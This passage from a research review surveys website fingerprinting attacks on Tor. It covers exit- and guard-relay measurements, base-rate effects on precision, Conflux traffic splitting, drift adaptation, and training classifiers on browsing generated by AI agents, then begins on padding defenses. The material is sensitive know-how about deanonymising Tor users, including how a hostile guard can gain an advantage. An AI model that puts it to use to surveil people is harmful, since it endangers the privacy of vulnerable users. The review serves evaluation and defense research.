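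The paper's own curves have the same shape. For Deep Fingerprinting, precision at r = 10 stays close to precision at r = 1, but it falls rapidly at r = 1,000. In another of the paper's experiments, at a recall of 90 percent, the false-positive rate was about 0.2 percent and precision at r = 100 was about 80 percent. That recall is slightly lower than the table's, and the precision is several points above the table's 73 percent.

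An attacker can trade recall for precision by raising the threshold. At a false-positive rate of about 0.05 percent, Deep Fingerprinting still had an error rate below 25 percent on more than 71 percent of the monitored pages. If its overall recall at that false-positive rate were 75 percent, precision at r = 1,000 would be about 60 percent.

Wang's 2020 paper tested how much precision an attack can gain by giving up recall. At r = 1,000, the best existing attacks reached 14 percent precision. Adding rules that reject doubtful matches raised precision to at least 86 percent, with recall allowed to fall as low as 20 percent. Wang argues that an attacker with high precision and low recall threatens privacy more than one with high recall and many false alarms. A whistleblower might not accept even a 10 percent chance of exposure, and people tend to return to the same pages. If each visit has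 an independent 20 percent chance of detection, the chance that at least one of ten visits is detected is 89 percent.

However, all the visits in Wang's test were synthetic, and very low false-positive rates are hard to measure. In Wang's example, a classifier with a recall of 45 percent raises 4 false alarms in 80,000 visits. Its precision at r = 1,000 appears to be 90 percent, but with so few false alarms, the true value could be as low as 76 percent.

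### Training on genuine visits at Tor exits

An exit relay can label traces of real Tor visits because it looks up each site's name, whereas an observer on the entry side can only record them. In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) used an exit relay to run the first evaluation on real Tor visits. The relay replaced each site's name with an irreversible code, passed the traces to a classifier in memory and stored none of them. They tested the classifier on each new visit before training it on that visit.

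Cherubin and colleagues drew their monitored sites from the 100 most popular at their relay, which observed 3.9 million traces from 671,149 sites during one week in July 2020. Accuracy was above 95 percent with 5 monitored sites, but below 80 percent with 25 and around 60 percent with nearly all 100. They suggest that as the list grows, a visit to an unmonitored site is more likely to resemble a visit to a monitored one. They conclude that an attacker who wants to monitor more than about 5 to 25 sites is unlikely to succeed.

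Accuracy varied widely between sites, which these averages don't show. The researchers also listed 1,000 sites of varying popularity, and users visited 307 of them during the test week. For 262 of those 307, the classifier missed more than 75 percent of the visits. Its average accuracy was still about 60 percent because one site received more than 15,000 visits and the classifier recognized nearly all of them. Cherubin and colleagues suspect that these were automatic update checks by Tor Browser, but they could not confirm this because of their privacy precautions.

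An experiment in April 2021 compared training on synthetic visits, made by an automated browser, with training on genuine visits, and tested both on genuine visits. On the most favorable of ten sets of five sites, average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, was 0.52 after training on genuine visits and 0.03 after training on synthetic ones. This is strong evidence that scores from automated browsers do not carry over directly to real traffic. But the automated browser had opened a fixed list of 1,000 addresses ten times each, while real users could open any page on the same sites. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of automation from the effect of training on the wrong pages.

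All these tests took place at the exit, where an attacker already knows the destination. A real attacker would use the classifier at the entry, where the same visit looks slightly different because delays along the circuit change the order of the cells. Cherubin and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy in a closed world with their own automated visits. When they tested a classifier trained at the exit on entry traffic instead of exit traffic, accuracy fell from 91.2 to 86.4 percent with 5 sites, from 76.2 to 65.1 percent with 50, and from 52.2 to 34.1 percent with 750.

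### What genuine Tor traffic looks like

Cherubin and two colleagues destroyed their models to protect users, so other researchers could not repeat the test. One of those colleagues, Rob Jansen of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, then planned a lasting dataset of real Tor traffic. When he asked the Tor community for comments on the plan, he pointed out that research crawlers mostly open front pages, use few different browsers and run for a short period. The attacks might work well in the laboratory because the test traffic is so simple.

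The collection is called GTT23, for "genuine Tor traces" and the year of measurement. For *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) ran eight exit relays for 13 weeks and recorded a random sample of circuits. For each circuit, they kept the directions and times of up to 5,000 cells and a coded version of the first site name it looked up. They destroyed the secret value used in the coding so nobody can compute the codes of known site names and look them up in the data.

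The GTT23 dataset contains 13.9 million circuits to 1.14 million domains. About 96 percent of the circuits connected to ports that normally carry web traffic, but the median circuit had only 25 cells, enough for about 10 kilobytes. More than 90 percent of web pages exceed 450 kilobytes, so most circuits cannot have carried a whole page. Some probably failed early. Circuits to the same domain also varied greatly in length. Among domains with at least two circuits, more than half had a standard deviation larger than the mean.

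The relays recorded only one circuit for 80 percent of the domains. An attacker who relies on exit relays for training examples would therefore collect very few for most sites, and would have to visit the less popular ones himself. Because so many sites are rarely visited, an open-world classifier also constantly receives traffic unlike anything in its training set.

Jansen and colleagues compared GTT23 with 28 earlier datasets, which mostly consisted of visits to popular front pages. None of the 28 reproduced the rates at which real users visit different sites. GTT23 is also limited for fingerprinting research, because its labels identify only the domain, not the page, and its traces come from the exit, while the attack takes place at the entry.

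### Moving the traces from exit to entry

In a second paper from 2024, *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor*, the same three researchers tried to correct for the difference in position by replaying exit traces through a simulated Tor network and recording the traffic at the simulated entry. Without this correction, training at the exit and testing at the entry reduced accuracy by 17 percent in the median case and 93 percent in the worst. According to the University of Edinburgh's notice of a March 2025 talk by Jansen, the work involved more than 3,500 classifiers and suggested that real-world attacks are harder than researchers had thought.

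*CELLSHIFT* (Jansen, 2026) reports that the simulation left out many of the control cells that manage a circuit, which made the replayed traces too short. They resembled real entry traces less than the uncorrected exit traces did. The flaw affected both the training and the test data in 2024, which may have limited the harm, but it makes those results less certain.

CellShift replaces the simulation with a calculation. Suppose a message takes 120 milliseconds to travel from the exit to the user and back. The round trip has six hops, so each takes about 20 milliseconds, and the entry is two hops from the exit. A cell that the exit sends toward the user at 0 milliseconds passes the entry at about 40. A cell that the exit receives from the user at 50 milliseconds must have passed the entry at about 10. The two cells therefore pass the entry in the reverse of the order recorded at the exit. CellShift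 estimates the delay repeatedly during each circuit and sorts the cells into the order in which they would have passed the entry.

To check the method, Jansen recorded 31,680 automated page loads at both ends of the circuit. The exit traces differed from the real entry traces at an average of 147 out of 5,000 positions before correction and 126 after. The correction removes only part of the distortion, but all ten classifiers Jansen tried recognized the corrected traces better than the uncorrected ones.

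Jansen then applied the method to GTT23. He also created several versions of each training trace with different delays, so that a classifier would learn to ignore the speed of a particular circuit. In a closed world of 100 popular sites, this raised the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting from 46 to 70 percent. The same classifier had identified more than 98 percent of synthetic visits to 95 sites in the laboratory. Part of that gap comes from the labels, because a visit labeled with a site in GTT23 could be to any of its pages.

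Jansen's most realistic test kept the natural base rates and used only training data older than the test data. He trained a separate Deep Fingerprinting classifier for each of the 200 most popular sites and retrained it once, halfway through the 13 weeks. A site could have as few as 30 visits among roughly 900,000 test traces. Median recall was 66 percent and median precision 21 percent. Classifiers trained directly on exit traces had a median recall of 22 percent and a median precision of 30 percent.

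Choosing each classifier's threshold to maximize precision, while keeping recall at 20 percent or higher, raised median precision to 49 percent. Even so, most reports were false for half of these popular sites. Training on uncorrected exit traces gave a median of 23 percent on the same traffic, so a better training method can more than double precision, and earlier failures on genuine traffic were partly due to training.

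### A test from the position of a guard

Shadbeh and colleagues object to training at the exit because an attacker can visit the monitored pages himself, record the traffic at his own guard and label each trace with the exact page. They ran a guard relay in Canada and collected more than 800,000 traces, combining synthetic visits to monitored pages with genuine visits to other pages.

A guard can tell circuits apart, and Tor Browser opens a separate circuit for each site in the address bar, so a hostile guard can separate a page load from a video playing in another tab. Tor clients also keep the same guards for months, which gives a hostile guard many chances to observe the same user.

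The first monitored set contained 103 pages from sites ranked just below 10,000th in popularity. Shadbeh and colleagues chose sites that real users would rarely visit because they labeled all genuine traffic as unmonitored, so any genuine visit to a monitored page would be mislabeled. Computers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom opened each page at least 200 times in an automated Tor Browser. For the genuine traffic, the guard recorded only the direction and time of each cell, plus temporary numbers for connections and circuits. It stored no user addresses and could not see the destinations.

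Most circuits through the guard did not look like web browsing. The guard handled about 1.3 million client circuits a day, and the researchers kept about 1 percent of them. They removed connections that opened more than 10,000 circuits, circuits that began with an unexpected sequence of cells, and circuits with fewer than 200 cells. The 200-cell minimum removed 99.4 percent of the circuits that had passed the earlier checks, which is consistent with the very short circuits in GTT23.

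The length limit did not inflate the attack's results. The smallest monitored page produced about 300 cells, so a real attacker could also discard shorter circuits, and keeping them would have added many easy rejections to the test. The limit does affect the meaning of r, which here counts only the circuits that look like page loads. The researchers also trimmed the beginning and end of every trace, because a classifier might otherwise have learned to recognize how the automated browser shut down.

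They tested five attacks under two conditions. In the harder one, the monitored training visits came from Australia and the monitored test visits from Canada. In the easier one, both countries contributed to both sets. The unmonitored training and test traffic were collected a month apart. The table gives precision at r = 10.

| Attack | Australia to Canada: precision | Recall | Both countries mixed: precision | Recall |
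|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 95.6% | 92.2% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Tik-Tok | 90.1% | 84.4% | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| k-fingerprinting | 71.7% | 30.7% | 97.0% | 91.5% |
| Holmes | 17.6% | 0.4% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 8.9% | 3.1% | 98.0% | 96.8% |

Deep Fingerprinting scored close to its laboratory results even though the background traffic came from real users. This is good evidence that real background traffic does not by itself defeat the attack. However, the recall figures come only from automated visits to one page at a time. Real visitors may stop a page from loading, follow a link before the page finishes loading, or have other pages of the same site open.

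A classifier might also reject some unmonitored visits because they look human, since all monitored visits came from automated browsers and all unmonitored visits came from people. Trimming the traces and testing on a different network reduce this risk but cannot rule it out. This difference could not have helped the classifier tell the 103 monitored pages apart, because all of those visits were automated. Shadbeh and colleagues say the next step is to test with genuine, correctly labeled monitored visits.

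They also estimated what an observer without circuit numbers, such as an internet provider, could achieve. To do this, they merged all the traffic on a user's connection during each page load. In the test from Australia to Canada, Deep Fingerprinting then had a precision of 93.6 percent at r = 10 and a recall of 90.5 percent, only slightly below its results at the guard. But the researchers took the start and end of each monitored page load from their own computers and used circuit lifetimes to divide up the unmonitored traffic. An internet provider would have to find those boundaries from the encrypted stream.

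### Why timing-based attacks failed on another network

Robust Fingerprinting, designed to tolerate changes in traffic, did almost as badly as Holmes when the test moved from Australia to Canada. It counts cells in time slots that are about 44 milliseconds long by default. A round trip to the guard took 223 milliseconds from the computer in Australia and 68 from the one in Canada. That difference spans several slots, so the same page load produced a different pattern of counts. Longer slots helped a little, but recall never rose above about 19 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. Deep Fingerprinting, which uses only the order of incoming and outgoing cells, reached about 94 percent.

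Shadbeh and colleagues confirmed the role of timing by adding random delays of up to 20 milliseconds between cells in the monitored test traces. This time the training data came from both countries. Robust Fingerprinting's recall fell from about 98 to 31 percent, and Holmes's fell from 96 to 79 percent. Deep Fingerprinting lost about 3 percentage points, and only because the longer traces ran past the time limit. Tik-Tok, which uses both order and time, lost about 6 points.

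This weakness limits an attacker who trains in only one place. With both countries in the training set, all five attacks did well, but the test visits came from the same two networks as the training visits, so the experiment doesn't show how the attacks would do on a third network. Early recognition also suffered. Deep Fingerprinting needed 90 percent of a page load to reach a recall of about 80 percent between Australia and Canada, and Holmes, which is designed for early recognition, detected almost nothing at any stage.

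### Splitting a page load between two guards

Tor's *Conflux* feature can now send one page load over two circuits, called legs, which share an exit but usually have different guards. Tor's developers introduced Conflux to make browsing faster, and by default it prefers the leg with the shorter round-trip time. An internet provider still sees both legs because both cross the user's connection, while a guard sees only the leg that passes through it.

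Shadbeh and colleagues collected a second dataset about eight months after Conflux arrived in Tor Browser, with 112 monitored pages and 31,724 genuine unmonitored traces. They set up their automated clients so that one Conflux leg always passed through their guard. About 65 percent of the monitored traces contained less than half of the page's cells. Deep Fingerprinting, trained in Australia and tested in Canada, had an F1 score of 0.379 at r = 10, down from 0.939 in the first dataset. The best result was 0.547, from Robust Fingerprinting trained in the United Kingdom, where round-trip times were similar to those in Canada.

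The protection depends on which guard is faster. A guard with a shorter round-trip time tends to carry the start of the page load, which is especially useful for fingerprinting, and a larger share of the rest. To simulate this advantage, the researchers delayed traffic between their Canadian client and all competing guards. Adding 128 milliseconds to the competitors' round trips raised the median share of the page that the researchers' guard carried from about 42 to 76 percent. At a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, recall rose from 52.2 to 88.1 percent for Robust Fingerprinting and from 18.9 to 73.6 percent for Deep Fingerprinting.

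These figures apply when a hostile guard already carries one of the legs. The experiment does not measure how often that would happen, or how often a hostile guard would be 128 milliseconds faster than the other guard. After excluding connections that opened huge numbers of circuits, Shadbeh and colleagues also classified about 74 percent of the remaining genuine circuits as not using Conflux. Older software and connections to onion services do not support it. The researchers recommend that Tor's developers look for ways to split traffic that give a fast guard less of an advantage.

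### Why the studies disagree

The main tests differ in what they ask the classifier to recognize and in which visits are genuine.

| Test | Monitored test visits | Unmonitored test visits | Label | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherubin and colleagues | Genuine, at the exit | Genuine, at the exit | Site | Accuracy above 95% with 5 sites, below 80% with 25 |
| Jansen, CellShift | Genuine, corrected to the entry | Genuine, corrected to the entry | Site | Median recall 66%, median precision 21% at natural base rates |
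| Shadbeh and colleagues | Synthetic, at the guard | Genuine, at the guard | Page | Recall 92.2%, precision 95.6% at r = 10 |

Shadbeh and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results of Cherubin's team: the move from exit to entry, labels that cover whole sites, and too few training examples for some sites. The move cannot explain why accuracy fell when the number of sites rose from 5 to 25, because Cherubin's team trained and tested at the exit in that experiment. The labels are a more convincing explanation. A news site may have thousands of articles with different traces, and giving them all the same label is much harder than recognizing a single page. The article that a user opens may also be missing from the training data.

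Which task is more realistic depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to know who reads a particular guide for protesters can train on that page, while one who wants to detect any visit to a large news site has to recognize all its pages. Mitseva and Panchenko (2024) point out in *Stop, Don't Click Here Anymore* that users often visit several pages of a site, and that most attacks ignore this information. Whole sites could therefore be easier to recognize from a sequence of visits than tests with single traces suggest.

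The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Jansen accepts that an attacker may train on any data, including synthetic visits, as long as the test is realistic. He objects to testing on synthetic visits because they leave out the varied ways people browse. Shadbeh and colleagues reply that Tor Browser makes its users look alike and deletes cookies when it closes, so a person and a crawler that open the same page should load nearly the same files. They add that many sensitive pages are static, and that if clean, complete page loads are easy to identify, Tor users who produce them are at risk even if others are not. They concede that synthetic visits do not capture the changing content of the most popular sites, which are the sites Cherubin's team and Jansen mostly monitored.

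Base rates account for another part of the disagreement. The precision of 95.6 percent applies to a user who opens a monitored page in one of every eleven visits. Shadbeh and colleagues estimate that at most one in 10,000 Tor visits goes to any given page they monitored. All 103 pages together would then receive at most about 1 percent of visits, so r would be about 100 or more for an attacker who watches Tor users in general. At r = 1,000, the extrapolated precision is about 21 percent, the same as Jansen's median. The two tests are too different for this to count as agreement, but the base rate alone could explain much of the gap between 95.6 and 21 percent.

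This matters most for mass surveillance, which Jansen chose to study because it could harm many people at low cost. The guard in Canada carried roughly 13,000 circuits a day that looked like page loads. At a false-positive rate of 0.34 percent, an attacker there would get about 44 false alarms a day, spread over many innocent users. For an attacker who already suspects a few people of reading a few specific pages, r is lower, and repeated reports about the same person can strengthen the evidence. The results of Shadbeh and colleagues are more relevant to that attacker. Even Cherubin's team found high accuracy with five popular sites, so neither group's results justify dismissing the threat to chosen targets.

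People in the Tor community have long questioned the laboratory scores. Wang recounts that a Tor developer criticized website fingerprinting in 2013 for failing in the open world. The Tor Research Safety Board, which advises researchers on protecting Tor's users, later reviewed the plans for both exit measurements. Its reviewers told Cherubin and colleagues that real data could show how well the attack works in practice, and judged the remaining risk to users small. They also worried that the researchers might learn which sensitive sites people visit, and suggested recruiting volunteers. The researchers decided against this because volunteers would not represent the variety of Tor users. The board raised no objections to the plan for GTT23.

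The 2026 guard study has drawn less response. A user summarized it on the Tor Project's forum in a thread titled *Paper on success of website fingerprinting attacks against Tor*. The replies soon turned to browser fingerprinting, a different technique that identifies a device by its software and hardware, and the Tor Project did not assess the study in the thread.

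## Changing websites, varied users and training data made by AI agents

Websites change after an attacker trains a classifier on them, and the people he watches use different networks and versions of Tor and visit different pages than he did. The resulting change in a site's traffic, called *drift*, makes the classifier less accurate. An attacker can record new training visits, but he has to keep doing so, and he often doesn't know how his targets' conditions differ from his own. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by letting classifiers learn from unlabeled traffic and by having AI agents browse the web in place of people.

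### Why a trained classifier loses accuracy

The most obvious reason traffic changes is that site operators replace articles, images, advertisements and scripts. But a page's traffic changes faster than the page itself. For *ResAware*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) loaded websites from six places around the world over five months, using ordinary HTTPS and proxies instead of Tor. They trained two classifiers of the same design, one on the packets and the other on the list of files the browser fetched, with their types and sizes. Both were almost perfect at first, but after 150 days the F1 score had fallen to 64.9 percent with packets and 83.5 percent with the file list.

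An eavesdropper cannot see that list, and the packets he sees also depend on congestion, routing and the order of the browser's requests. Distance also changes the delays, so several attacks that Shadbeh and colleagues trained in Australia failed in Canada.

A user's earlier visits also change the traffic. Tor Browser stores copies of the files it fetches in a cache until the session ends, so a second visit to a site in the same session may download less than the first. Researchers usually switch caching off when they collect traces. *Towards Model Drift Resistant Website Fingerprinting with Time-Series LLMs* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, reports preliminary results with caching left on. Its traces cover 1,000 popular sites and include a second load 15 seconds after the first. The convolutional network of Rimmer and colleagues scored 57.1 percent on these traces, compared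 with 89.6 percent on an older collection without caching. The two collections also differ in age and in the sites they cover, so caching may explain only part of the gap.

### Adapting a classifier with intercepted traffic

An attacker who watches Tor users records plenty of fresh traffic, but it has no labels. *Enhancing Website Fingerprinting Attacks against Traffic Drift* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proteus, a method that uses this traffic to adjust an existing classifier during the attack.

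It first adjusts the network so that the new traces, as a group, lie in the same region of its feature space as the old ones. This assumes drift changes the traffic of different sites in similar ways. The classifier also keeps training on the old labeled traces so that it can still tell the sites apart.

Proteus then makes the classifier more decisive by minimizing

average entropy of the predictions − entropy of the average prediction.

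Suppose there are two new traces and two possible sites. If the classifier is undecided about both traces, each prediction has an entropy of one bit, and so does the average of the two predictions, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. If it confidently assigns both traces to the same site, the result is 0 − 0 = 0. If it confidently assigns them to different sites, the result is 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest of the three. The formula therefore favors confident predictions, but not a classifier that gives every trace the same label. Finally, Proteus selects the predictions with low entropy, which it treats as most likely to be correct, and trains on them as if they were true labels.

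Deng and colleagues recorded more than 350,000 traces over the live Tor network in 2024 and 2025, from 102 monitored sites and 20,000 others. They tested six kinds of drift: the passage of time, different Tor versions, different network locations, visits to unfamiliar pages, visits to unmonitored sites, and defenses that disguise the traffic. The table shows closed-world F1 scores, in percent, for drift over time.

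| Days since training | Deep Fingerprinting | Robust Fingerprinting | Proteus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 71.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 |
| 30 | 65.8 | 81.6 | 91.2 |
| 90 | 55.2 | 72.0 | 90.7 |
| 150 | 48.9 | 66.3 | 86.3 |
| 270 | 44.5 | 59.6 | 82.3 |

Proteus's main reported result is an average relative improvement of 94.24 percent in F1 over eight earlier attacks. This matches the average of the eight relative gains in the 270-day test, where Proteus scored 82.3 percent and the others scored between 28.6 and 59.6 percent. The weakest attacks contribute most to this average, since Proteus's relative gain was 187 percent over the weakest but only 38 percent over the strongest, Robust Fingerprinting. Proteus used Robust Fingerprinting as its underlying classifier, so the rise from 59.6 to 82.3 percent, about 23 points, better measures what the adaptation adds.

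The next table makes the same comparison for other kinds of drift. The "about 63" is calculated from the reported relative gain.

| Change between training and test | Robust Fingerprinting alone | With Proteus |
|---|---|---|
| Tor version 0.4.8 to 0.4.5 | about 63 | 88.3 |
| Singapore to Germany | 20.9 | 81.7 |
| Singapore to the United Kingdom | 17.4 | 84.6 |
| Front pages to other pages of the same sites | 44.8 | 55.2 |
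| 270 days, open world | 36.8 | 73.9 |
| 270 days, two page loads with 80% overlap | 48.5 | 73.6 |

A small shift in traffic can do more harm than a large one. Deng and colleagues measured shifts in traffic with a statistical distance, which was 8.8 between the oldest and newest Tor versions and 2.5 between Singapore and Germany. Yet the change of country harmed Robust Fingerprinting, which is sensitive to delays, far more than the change of Tor version did.

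Proteus helped least when users opened pages other than the front page, with an F1 score of 55.2 percent. An attacker who has trained only on front pages still can't reliably recognize visits to the rest of a site.

The adaptation also depends on varied traffic. Proteus improved accuracy after 270 days by 3.7 percent when the unlabeled traces came from 40 sites, and by 29.9 percent when they came from 100. An internet provider with many Tor users might see enough variety, but someone who watches a single person probably would not. The entropy formula also favors predictions that are spread evenly over the sites, whereas real visits are concentrated on a few popular ones. The researchers made all the visits themselves, so the results don't show how well Proteus would work on such uneven traffic.

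New labels are still useful. With another classifier, NetCLR, Proteus raised F1 from 43.9 to 52.7 percent after 270 days without new labels. Retraining alone on a small number of newly labeled traces gave 56.8 percent, and doing both gave 63.4 percent.

### Several difficulties at once

Most new attacks address one practical problem, and their inventors test them mainly on that problem. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests eleven attacks under six conditions: defenses, drift, several open tabs, incomplete page loads, an open world and a shortage of labeled examples. The table shows percentage scores for four of the attacks. ARES is designed for several open tabs.

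| Attack | Accuracy under drift | F1 after 40% of the loading time | Average precision with 2 to 5 tabs | Accuracy after 480 days, with 10 new labeled traces per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 52.5 | 42.9 | 46.3 | 43.2 |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 69.1 | 71.6 | 3.4 | 70.0 |
| ARES | 66.0 | 7.4 | 78.4 | 61.3 |
| Holmes | 64.6 | 90.2 | 25.7 | 44.7 |

Each of the last three attacks has the best result in at least one column and a poor result in another. Deng and colleagues used genuine visits from GTT23 for the open-world test. The best of the eleven attacks had a precision of 50.3 percent when there was one unmonitored visit for each monitored one, and 36.3 percent when there were five.

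Most of these tests apply one difficulty at a time, but the last column combines drift with a shortage of labels. The Proteus experiments also combine difficulties, and they suggest that one can worsen another. Two weeks after training, moving from a closed to an open world lowered the F1 score of Robust Fingerprinting from 87.6 to 86.0 percent. After 270 days, the same move lowered it from 59.6 to 36.8 percent. An attack that tolerates each difficulty separately may therefore fail when they are combined.

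Several open tabs are mainly a problem for an internet provider, which has to identify every site from one mixed stream. Robust Fingerprinting counts all the packets in each time slot, whichever tab they belong to, and did no better than chance on mixed traffic. ARES checks separately for each monitored site's traffic, so it doesn't need to know how many tabs are open. *Hybrid CNN SSM Model for Robust Multi Tab Website Fingerprinting over Tor* notes that many other tests assume the number of tabs is known.

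With enough training data, attacks can separate the traffic of even five tabs. *DEMUX* (Yuan, 2026) divided the traffic into overlapping time windows, so that fewer patterns were split at a window's edge. In an open world with five tabs, this raised the precision of a newer version of ARES from 86.9 to 90.0 percent.

### People, scripts and AI agents

Even on an unchanged site, people scroll, search, watch videos and follow links, while an automated browser typically follows a fixed script. In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Song, Mekala and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They paid 30 people $20 an hour to browse 20 large sites, including Amazon, YouTube, Reddit, CNN and Wikipedia. Each person completed a few set tasks on a site and then explored it freely, usually for 20 to 40 minutes in total. In more than 60 percent of the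 sessions, the person stayed on a single page for over ten minutes.

The study produced more than 100 hours of browsing and 96 gigabytes of traffic. It used ordinary Chromium on a university network, not Tor, so packet sizes were visible. The researchers cut the traffic into segments of 5,000 packets, which could begin anywhere in a session, and trained nine existing classifiers to identify the site. For comparison, they collected ten times as many segments per site with a scripted browser.

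| Training traffic | Test traffic | F1 scores of the nine classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Scripted | 81.5–98.9% |
| Human | Human, same people | 58.3–80.0% |
| Human | Human, a person not in the training data | 25.4–50.5% |
| Scripted | Human | 2.2–9.6% |

The third row shows that differences between people cause a classifier to fail about half the time or more. In the fourth row, the classifier fails almost completely. Its average recall ranged from 4.4 to 10.2 percent, while random guessing among 20 sites would give 5 percent. Average recall equals accuracy when every site has the same number of segments.

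Such a complete failure is hard to attribute to behavior alone, because a scripted visit still fetches many of the same files from the same servers. The volunteers used a normal browser, while the script used one without a visible window, and this difference may have contributed. The descriptions of the script also conflict, since in one it selects products and plays videos, and in another it only loads a page, waits and moves on.

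Song and colleagues give three different figures for classifiers trained on scripted traffic and tested on human traffic. All of them scored under 10 percent according to the abstract and under 15 percent according to the introduction, while most stayed below 17 percent in an experiment that varied the amount of training data. The preprint, Song, Mekala and colleagues (2025), has the same three figures, so the published version did not resolve the discrepancy. The last experiment compares scripted traffic with agent traffic, which exists for only ten of the sites. If it used only those ten, random guessing would score 10 percent, and 17 percent would be nearly as poor a result as the others.

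Song and colleagues used two AI agents built on the language model Claude to get more realistic training data without hiring people. One agent plays a character, such as a price-sensitive shopper, and looks at a screenshot to choose the next action. The other carries out the action in a real browser. The agents produced 1,000 segments for each of the ten sites.

Adding this traffic to the human training data improved accuracy on traffic from people the classifier had never seen. In tests with five or ten sites, accuracy rose from 50.3 to 84.9 percent for Tik-Tok and from 53.6 to 77.3 percent for NetCLR. According to the abstract, agent traffic brings accuracy "into the 80% range", but these scores come from training on human and agent traffic combined. Part of the gain may come from the larger training set. For one classifier, accuracy on a new person rose from 61 to 76 percent as the combined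 data grew from 500 to 2,000 segments per site.

Training on agent traffic alone gave lower scores, 60.3 percent for a classifier called TMWF and 51.8 percent for NetCLR. These were still several times higher than the scores from scripted traffic, even though the scripted training set was up to eight times as large. Song and colleagues also say that training on agent traffic alone clearly beat training on other people's traffic, but the difference was small for NetCLR, which scored roughly 50 percent on ten sites when trained on human data.

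A gigabyte of traffic cost about $35 to collect from people and about $10 from agents, while scripted browsing costs almost nothing. At $10 per gigabyte, the roughly 70 gigabytes of agent traffic would have cost about $700. A separate comparison for ten sites gives lower costs, $8 to $30 for people and under $3 for agents, so the ratio is more reliable than the amounts.

The test used few sites, and a classifier that can tell ten famous sites apart may not be able to pick one out of thousands. The results also don't cover the small, mostly static pages that Shadbeh and colleagues consider most sensitive. The published version adds an open-world test with 40 further sites, in which accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percent with human training data and by 2 to 3 percent with the combined data. But the researchers reduced the traffic from those 40 sites to the amount they had for a single monitored site,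 so only about one segment in eleven was unmonitored, far fewer than in real browsing. In the preprint, Song and colleagues say that agents are still too expensive for most researchers to use on thousands of sites.

Agents can also imitate different kinds of user. In a follow-up paper, *PersonaFingerprint*, Song (2026) trained a classifier to infer both the site and the character the agent was playing. Giving more weight to the character during training raised accuracy in identifying it from about 45 to 80 percent, while accuracy in identifying the site fell from about 90 to 75 percent. The characters were simulated, so real people of different types may be harder to tell apart.

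### Pre-trained models and how many labels they need

An attacker can also *pre-train* a classifier on a large collection of unlabeled traffic, where it learns general patterns, and then train it on a few labeled traces of the sites he wants to monitor. Researchers use the same approach to recognize applications.

In *SCSM*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Proteus, pre-trained such a model for websites. During pre-training, they make two altered versions of a small group of traces by cutting the traces up, recombining the pieces, stretching or compressing time and hiding some stretches. The network learns to place both versions close together in its feature space and versions from other groups farther away. This teaches it to recognize what the versions share despite changes in order and timing, without using site labels.

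SCSM then needs ten labeled traces per site. With those traces, it reached 90.8 percent accuracy on the 95-site collection from 2018, while Deep Fingerprinting reached 82.4 percent.

The harder test used genuine Tor traffic from GTT23. Deng and colleagues pre-trained the model on the first seven weeks, gave it ten labeled traces for each of 200 sites, and tested it on the remaining six weeks. With new labels every week, the correct site was among the model's top three predictions 79.3 percent of the time. The same network without pre-training scored 65.1 percent. When the researchers supplied labels only in the eighth week, the score fell from 80.3 percent that week to 67.7 percent five weeks later. Pre-training therefore makes relabeling less work but doesn't remove the need for it. Top-three accuracy is also more lenient than ordinary accuracy, and the test was a closed world.

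A change of browser remained difficult. When the model was pre-trained only on Tor Browser traffic and then given ten labeled Chrome traces per site, its accuracy was 69.9 percent, compared with an average of 96.6 percent when only the guard's location changed. Traffic from several open tabs was even harder to classify. With 3,000 labeled traces in total, SCSM correctly identified 53.5 percent of the sites when two tabs were open and 23.7 percent when five were. ARES scored 19.9 and 9.0 percent under the same conditions, so its strong results elsewhere depend on having much more labeled data.

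### General AI systems in attack and defense research

Researchers have also used language models in the classifier. TraVerse, a 2026 attack, writes out the bursts of a trace as text and further trains a language model on that text. In the SCSM tests, it was the strongest of the earlier pre-trained attacks on GTT23. But when pre-training and target traffic came from different collections, its average F1 was 21 to 25 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for Robust Fingerprinting, which had no pre-training.

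Cui and colleagues had better results with Longformer, an older and smaller kind of language model. Their classifier scored 85.3 percent on the traces with caching, 28 points more than Rimmer and colleagues' network. On the older collection, it lost less than 2 points over six weeks of changes to the sites, while the other network lost about 8. The poster gives few details of the tests, and it is still unclear whether training on human language helps a program classify traffic.

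In all this work, people designed the attacks, and the AI systems generated training data or served as components. The Claude agents come closest to a wider role, because Claude also rewrote the instructions that produced poor browsing sessions. There is little published evidence so far that general AI systems devise new fingerprinting attacks or defenses, though researchers may use them for programming and analysis without reporting it.

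## Padding and delay: what they guarantee and what they cost

The attacks described so far work because different pages produce different traces. A defense has to make the traces more alike, either by adding dummy packets, which the receiving program discards, or by delaying real packets. It can't drop real packets, because the page would not load, and, as Cui and colleagues point out, it can't change their direction either.

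Dummy packets use bandwidth and holding packets back takes time. Khajavi and Wang (2025), in *Lightening the Load*, define the two costs as

bandwidth overhead = dummy packets / real packets,

time overhead = extra loading time / loading time without the defense,

with each quantity added up over all the page loads in a test. Other researchers report the median page load or compare total bytes, so overheads from different papers are only roughly comparable.

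### Why padding each packet was not enough

Early defenses mostly disguised the sizes of individual packets. *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (Dyer, Coull and colleagues, 2012) tested nine of them on traffic through an encrypted SSH proxy, which leaves packet sizes visible. Some added a fixed or random amount to each packet, and two made one page's packet lengths resemble another's. Bandwidth overheads ranged from 3 to 86 percent. Against each defense, the best attacks still picked the right page out of 128 about 80 percent of the time or more, compared with 0.7 percent for random guessing.

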